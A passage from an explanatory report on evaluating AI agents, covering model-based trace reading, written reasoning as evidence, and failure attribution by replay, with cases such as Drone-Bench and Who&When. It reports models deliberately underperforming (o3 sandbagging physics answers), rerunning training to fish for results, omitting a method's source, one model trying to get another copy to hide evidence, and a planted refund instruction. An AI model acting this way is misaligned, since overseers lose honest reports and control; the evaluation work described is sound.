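where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance. Kirgis and colleagues treated their own judgement of the 50 airline tasks as correct and compared it with three others. The values of kappa follow from their counts.

| Reader | Tasks flagged | Shared with the 25 flagged by Kirgis and colleagues | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
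| A team at Amazon | 24 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.44 |

The models missed very few flawed tasks but also flagged many sound ones. Deleting every task GPT-5 flagged would have removed 12 of the 25 sound tasks. People also disagreed with each other, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgements were almost as close to those of Kirgis and colleagues as the Amazon team's were. But Kirgis and colleagues obtained a first set of judgements from the models before making their own, which may have increased their agreement with the models.

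How accurately a model reads a trace depends on the question. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.998 on a combined measure of precision and recall when judging whether an agent had refused, in 400 samples that Dubois and colleagues labelled. Refusals are comparatively easy to recognise, whereas finding a fault in an airline task requires comparing a conversation with a policy, a database and an answer key.

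In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's own, narrower check, people examined 31 to 49 flagged traces for one question on each of three benchmarks, and precision ranged from 0.87 to 1.00. Kapoor and colleagues did not measure recall, because finding missed cases in such long traces takes far more work. Their counts of shortcuts may therefore be too low.

Precision also depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a reader catches 95% of cheating and wrongly flags 2% of honest episodes. If agents cheat in 20% of 10,000 episodes, the reader flags 1,900 cheating episodes and 160 honest ones, a precision of 92%. If they cheat in 1%, it flags 95 cheating episodes and 198 honest ones, and precision falls to 32%. The reader is still useful, because people can check 293 traces but not 10,000, but its raw count would be about three times the true number of 100.

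Model readers are still worth using despite these errors, but their findings need checking. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model too unreliable to do a long task may still read traces well, because looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. Their results support using a model to find possible examples of a behaviour, but not to confirm them alone.

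### Written reasoning as evidence

Many traces include the reasoning a model wrote before it acted, but this reasoning may not explain the action. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern. The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, are long out of date, but the experiment shows that a fluent explanation can leave out the reason for the answer.

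A model's reasoning can also reveal things that its actions would not. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests by Apollo Research in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because it would face a penalty for doing too well. In another case, it considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so its final answers would have been the same if it had never considered doing so.

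An admission in the trace is stronger evidence of misconduct than silence is of good conduct. When Claude Fable 5 wrote that it was fishing for better results, it had little reason to invent that motive, and the repeated training runs in the trace matched what it wrote. If its reasoning had called the reruns a routine check, the runs would still have shown that something was wrong.

A model's actions can also show what it leaves out of its writing. In a later part of Epoch AI's experiment, GPT-6 Astra built its technique on a partial version of SDPO but didn't mention SDPO. The model's training data probably included the SDPO paper, and the trace showed that the model had searched the starting code for "SDPO".

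A trace with no signs of misconduct may become harder to interpret as models improve. METR approves of OpenAI's policy of not training models against their written reasoning, because such training would pressure a model to hide its intentions. METR adds that it could become more worried if future models show far fewer signs of misconduct, since they may have learned to avoid detection. One incident that OpenAI reported to METR already involved an attempt to have another copy of the model conceal evidence.

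Outside testers often can't see a model's reasoning. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning for its evaluation, but ARC Prize could not read what GPT-6 Astra carried from one request to the next. When the reasoning is missing or doubtful, testers can change the circumstance they suspect caused an action and rerun the episode from that point. Anthropic did this when it replayed Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company, described earlier.

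## Finding the cause of a failure

A trace shows what happened before an agent failed, but not which of those events caused the failure. In the invented trace from earlier, the mug slipped from the gripper on the way to the tray. The grip may have been too weak, the arm may have moved too fast, or the handle may have been too wet for any grip to hold. Each cause would need a different fix. *Failure attribution* means identifying the step and the component that caused an episode to fail.

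### The decisive error

Researchers often define the *decisive error* as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, write this as a formula. Keep everything in a failed episode before step *t*, replace the action at step *t* with a workable correction, and let the agent carry on from there. Call the new episode τ̃ₜ, and let *Z* be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The decisive error is at step

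*t*\* = min{*t* : *Z*(τ̃ₜ) = 1}

An agent's first mistake may not be decisive, because agents sometimes recover. The step that does the visible damage may not be decisive either. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The money is lost when the agent issues the refund, but the agent had already decided to do that in the step before.

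Calling a weak grip the decisive error implies that the robot would have delivered the mug if it had gripped harder. The trace can't confirm this because it records only what happened. In a simulator, a tester can restore the state just before the grip, command a stronger one and see whether the mug arrives. On hardware, the tester can't restore the mug, the arm and the moisture on the handle exactly, so they can only set up similar scenes many times, half with each grip, and compare the success rates. The comparison shows whether a stronger grip usually helps, but not whether it would have prevented this particular failure.

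### Sorting failures into types

The easiest method is to have people or a language model read finished traces and assign each failure a type from a list, called a taxonomy. MAST, a taxonomy for teams of language-model agents, has 14 types. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), MAST covers more than 1,600 traces and shows that poor coordination and poor system design do as much harm as individual models' errors.

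Such counts help developers decide what to investigate first, but they don't establish causes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) note in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that MAST's own study found that agents failed to verify results in many successful runs.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also give an example from their own work. Of 9,199 successful attacks on agents, 84.9% reached the agent through the reply of an online service. But 84.6% of the tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way, so the high share isn't evidence that agents are especially vulnerable to such replies. After they adjusted for the kind of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, the odds ratio comparing service replies with local files was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data therefore don't show whether service replies are more dangerous than local files.

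A label may also record how an episode ended instead of why. Chen and colleagues (October 2026) labelled all 645 failed attempts by GPT-6 Astra in Embodied Playground, their collection of simulated robot puzzles and household tasks. They labelled 97 of its 115 failed attempts at interlocking lock puzzles "contact". The instructions for these puzzles did not fully state how much contact was forbidden, so the label alone does not show that the robot was clumsy. Across all the tasks, incomplete information about a rule or threshold affected 574 of the 645 failures. The agent might have failed many of these tasks anyway, but finding out would require running them again with complete rules.

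### Replacing a component or removing an input

Testers can check a suspected component by replacing it with a perfect one and running the task again. In ChainSWE, a benchmark that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, coding agents repair a series of bugs in the same program, so a bad repair can make later ones harder. Agents fixed 36.5% of the bugs when they continued from their own earlier work and 58.9% when the testers first replaced that work with a correct version. The comparison shows that inherited mistakes lower the success rate, but not which early mistake affected which later repair. Agents still failed to fix 41% of the bugs when they started from correct code, so inherited mistakes don't explain every failure.

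The same method identified handling equipment as the main difficulty in EmbodiedLab, where agents succeeded far more often once the researchers did it for them. A replacement is also informative when the agent still fails. In Embodied Playground, GPT-6 Astra had data from inside the simulator, such as object positions, and still scored only 13.8% on first attempts, so trouble seeing where things were is unlikely to explain most of its failures. Measuring how much the extra data helped would require testing the same model with only camera images.

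Removing one input at a time, as in RoboColiseum's tests without depth or history, shows what an agent relies on but does little to explain why a particular episode failed. It can also miss an input that matters if another one carries the same information. A robot with a depth camera and a force sensor may detect contact with a table through either, so removing them one at a time would make both look unnecessary.

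### Replaying from a chosen step

Replay directly tests which error was decisive. At a chosen step, Shah's software can let the model choose its action again, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the record of earlier steps, or hand over to another model. It then runs the episode forward many times and reports how often the bad outcome occurs, with a confidence interval.

One rerun is not enough to find the cause of a failure, because the agent chooses partly at random. Suppose a robot drives to the kitchen, chooses a grip and lifts the mug. It chooses a bad grip 30% of the time, and always drops the mug when it does. After an episode with a bad grip, a tester reruns the episode from each step in turn.

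| Rerun from | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| The drive to the kitchen | 70% |
| The choice of grip | 70% |
| The lift | 0% |

Rerunning the drive also lets the robot choose its grip again, so the drive appears to matter as much as the grip. A tester who looked for the earliest step at which a rerun succeeded would probably blame the drive. Shah's software therefore picks the latest step at which a new decision still makes a measurable difference, which here is the choice of grip. That step is the last chance to save the episode, whereas the usual definition picks out the first step at which a correction would have been enough. The two methods can give different steps for the same failure, and both can be correct.

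*CausalFlow* (2026) describes a search for the smallest edit to a step that turns failure into success. If the agent succeeds when it continues from the edited step, this proves that the change was enough to rescue the run, but not that the original step was wrong. For example, a very firm grip might keep a robot from dropping a mug with a wet handle, even though an ordinary grip was reasonable and the real fault was the water.

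Testers can also change what the agent remembers. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, researchers took a false claim from a model's own reasoning and presented it as coming from another source, such as the user or a tool. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. Since the wording was identical, the apparent source must have caused the increase.

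Editing the record can create situations that could not otherwise arise. If an agent deleted a file and the tester removes the deletion from the record without restoring the file, the agent finds the file missing with no explanation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend branching off before the error in such cases, or changing the record and the environment together.

A replay can also differ from the original run because the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so any difference had to come from the environment. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the current position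 in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, every replay matched the original run.

The final grade was the same in every run, so comparing grades would not have revealed the fault. Nobody has measured how much such differences affect a language model's behaviour. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want testers to begin by replaying an episode unchanged and to publish how often the replay matches the original. They found no such figure for any of the replay methods they reviewed.

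### Drone-Bench and the wall

Drone-Bench, which Andon Labs built in consultation with Anthropic, tests whether a model can make a small drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. According to Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, Andon Labs divided this task into five subtasks, and the model writes the software for each.

| Subtask | What the software has to do |
|---|---|
| Reconstruct | Turn videos of the office into a 3D model, and that into a flat map of obstacles |
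| Localize | Match the drone's current view to a place on the map |
| Navigate | Plan a path between rooms on the map and fly it, using Localize to stay on course |
| Detect | Find the person in the drone's video from a reference photo of their face |
| Follow | Keep the person in view and at a steady distance |

Andon Labs reproduced each of the five subtasks in simulation and tested 15 models from three companies. Its staff, who are AI experts but not full-time roboticists, set a baseline by writing solutions to every subtask with the help of coding agents. Their solutions also completed the whole task with a real drone. A model passes a subtask if it does at least as well as the baseline.

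By mid-2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, had passed every subtask except Reconstruct, where the best result was about 47% of the baseline. Andon Labs then ran the model's software on the real drone. The software detected and followed the person noticeably better than the baseline, but it could not fly the drone between rooms. In one attempt, it misidentified a wall as a doorway and steered the drone into it.

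The drone crashed while following the path that Navigate had planned, so the forward movement was not the original error. Navigate planned a path through the wall because its input showed that spot as open. The map from Reconstruct may have had a gap where the wall stood, or the map may have been right and Localize may have given the wrong position for the drone, putting the path a metre or two to one side of the doorway.

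Anthropic attributes the failure to errors in the map, which compounded in localisation and navigation. The subtask scores support this, since Reconstruct is the only subtask that Claude Fable 5 never passed. But Localize may also have contributed. Claude Fable 5 reached the baseline in an average of only three of the five subtasks over ten simulations, so at least one subtask besides Reconstruct was unreliable, and Reconstruct and Localize were the two weakest subtasks across all the models.

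Andon Labs could help show whether the faulty map alone caused the crash by flying the drone again with the baseline's map and the rest of Claude Fable 5's software unchanged. Anthropic reports no such flight. If the drone found the doorway reliably, the faulty map would be enough to explain the crash. If it still hit the wall, something else would also need repair.

Anthropic expects the complete task to suddenly become feasible once a model can do Reconstruct. Testing the parts separately makes it possible to anticipate such a jump. But all five parts have to work in the same flight, so any unreliable part would still cause some flights to fail.

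The models' average runs trailed their best runs by about six months. Claude Fable 5's average performance in mid-2026 was about as good as earlier models' best single runs at the start of the year. Recording the best run as well as the average therefore gives some warning of what models will soon do regularly. The gap may differ in other settings, because Andon Labs tested slow flight in one office with few people.

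Models fail other drone tests for different reasons. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, models steer the drone directly instead of writing software for it. Small open models navigated well but had trouble following the required command format and ending the task properly, problems that a better map would not fix.

### Better movements, different failures

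LIBERO-Agent's failure analysis shows that the main cause of failure can change as agents improve. Diao and colleagues divided the five hardest tasks into 20 stages and ran each agent on each task three times, so each agent had 60 chances to complete a stage. They recorded by hand which stages the agent reached, which it completed and what went wrong in the others. In a *local* failure, the current movement fails, for example because the gripper slips off a handle. The other main category is the interference between stages described earlier. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

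| Agent (September 2026) | Stages reached | Reached but failed | Local failures | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 39 | 17 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | 18 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 22 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16 | 12 | 10 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5 had a local failure in 72% of the stages it reached, compared with 10% for GPT-6 Astra. Most of GPT-6 Astra's remaining failures involved interference, but it may be no worse than the others at protecting finished work. It had far more finished work to disturb, having completed 22 stages to Claude Opus 5's three. Interference was about as common per stage reached for GPT-6 Astra (23%) as for GPT-5.6 Sol (19%).

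At least four of GPT-6 Astra's 17 failures fit neither category. Diao and colleagues also describe geometric errors, in which the agent chooses the right object and the right operation but gets the position or angle wrong. In their example, the agent tries to insert a test tube the wrong way round. They do not count these errors, and the example comes from one of the short tasks, so the share of geometric errors in the long tasks is unknown.

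The counts suggest that a better grip would help GPT-6 Astra less than planning better where to put things down. But the counts are based on labels that people assigned after the failures. A tester could check a label by replaying the failure in a simulator. For example, if a pan blocks the microwave door, the tester can restore the state before the agent reaches for the door, move the pan aside and let the agent continue. If the door then opens, the pan was probably the cause.

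### Automatic attribution for software agents

Finding errors by hand is slow. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) hired three experts to mark errors in the traces of agent teams. Each expert needed about 31 minutes per trace for hand-built teams, whose traces averaged 33 steps. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the work.

The usual test of methods for finding the cause of a failure is Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Experts marked one step in each run as the decisive error. Finding that step also identifies the agent at fault, since each step belongs to one agent. A method that identifies only the agent still leaves all of that agent's steps to search. According to Shah, the best early method found the right step in only about 14% of runs.

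Accuracy has since improved. Jin and colleagues compared newer methods on Who&When and on a larger dataset, Who&When Pro (October 2026).

| Method | Who&When, automatically built teams | Who&When, hand-built teams | Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 16% | 6% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole trace at once | 27% | 18% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32% | 19% | 64% |
| ReCast | 45% | 33% | 91% |

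ReCast feeds the trace to Qwen3.5-27B and records the model's internal activity at each step, instead of prompting the model to identify the error. A small network, trained on traces with known errors, then ranks the steps by how likely each is to be the decisive error.

The 91% should be read with some caution. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying a successful run exactly up to some step and then inserting an error. This gives every failure a known origin, but inserted errors may be easier to spot than an agent's own. ReCast also trained on other runs from the same dataset, so it may have learned what inserted errors look like. An earlier tool from *AgenTracer*, which also learned from replayed runs and inserted errors, scored 37% and 21% on the two parts of Who&When.

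On Who&When, ReCast still picks the wrong step more often than the right one, but it could shorten a person's search. On part of another dataset, TraceElephant, it ranked the marked step first in 36% of runs and among the top five in 78%. A developer could replay the run from each of those five steps instead of from every step.

### Failures with several causes

All these scores depend on each failure having one right answer, but In and colleagues argue that many failures don't. Their three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. The experts sometimes disagreed about what the agents should have done. If one expert expects a web search and another thinks writing code is acceptable, they will find the error in different places.

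In and colleagues therefore rank steps by how many experts marked them and score a model on how closely its ranking matches the experts'. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 for hand-built teams, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking, and 0.79 for automatically built teams, compared with 0.31. They conclude that earlier tests underestimated how well models attribute failures.

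The objection is sound, but the evidence for that conclusion is weaker. A ranking score and a share of exact matches measure different things, so a higher number on one doesn't show that the other was unfair. Disagreement between experts doesn't prove that a failure had several causes either, because one expert may have missed something. Replay can help tell these cases apart.

Suppose a mug falls only if the grip is loose and the arm moves fast, so correcting either would have prevented the fall. Under the usual definition, the cause is whichever came first, although the other was just as necessary. Shah instead divides the blame using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory that averages how much each factor contributes across every possible order of adding the factors.

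Suppose that when the robot decides again, it chooses a loose grip 30% of the time and a fast movement 30% of the time, independently. If the tester keeps both original choices, the mug always falls. If the tester keeps only one, the mug falls 30% of the time, and if the tester keeps neither, 9%. Keeping the loose grip adds 21 percentage points to the risk when the robot chooses the movement again, and 70 points when the fast movement is kept. The grip's share is the average of these, 45.5 points. The fast movement has the same share, and the two add up to the whole rise from 9% to 100%. In an artificial test with the same total, Shah's software estimated shares of 44 and 45 points and gave almost none to a third step that had no effect.

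Shah has checked the method only on artificial cases like this one. It also takes a lot of computation for long episodes, because 30 steps can be kept or changed in about a billion combinations, so the software tries a random sample of them.

Under this definition, a failure has no decisive error when either of two faults is enough to cause it, because correcting only one doesn't produce a success. Suppose a robot misjudges where a mug's handle is and also has a gripper too worn to hold the mug. If only its vision is corrected, it still drops the mug, and if only the gripper is replaced, it still misses the handle. A developer who tries one repair at a time will see no improvement from either and may discard both, although the robot needs both.
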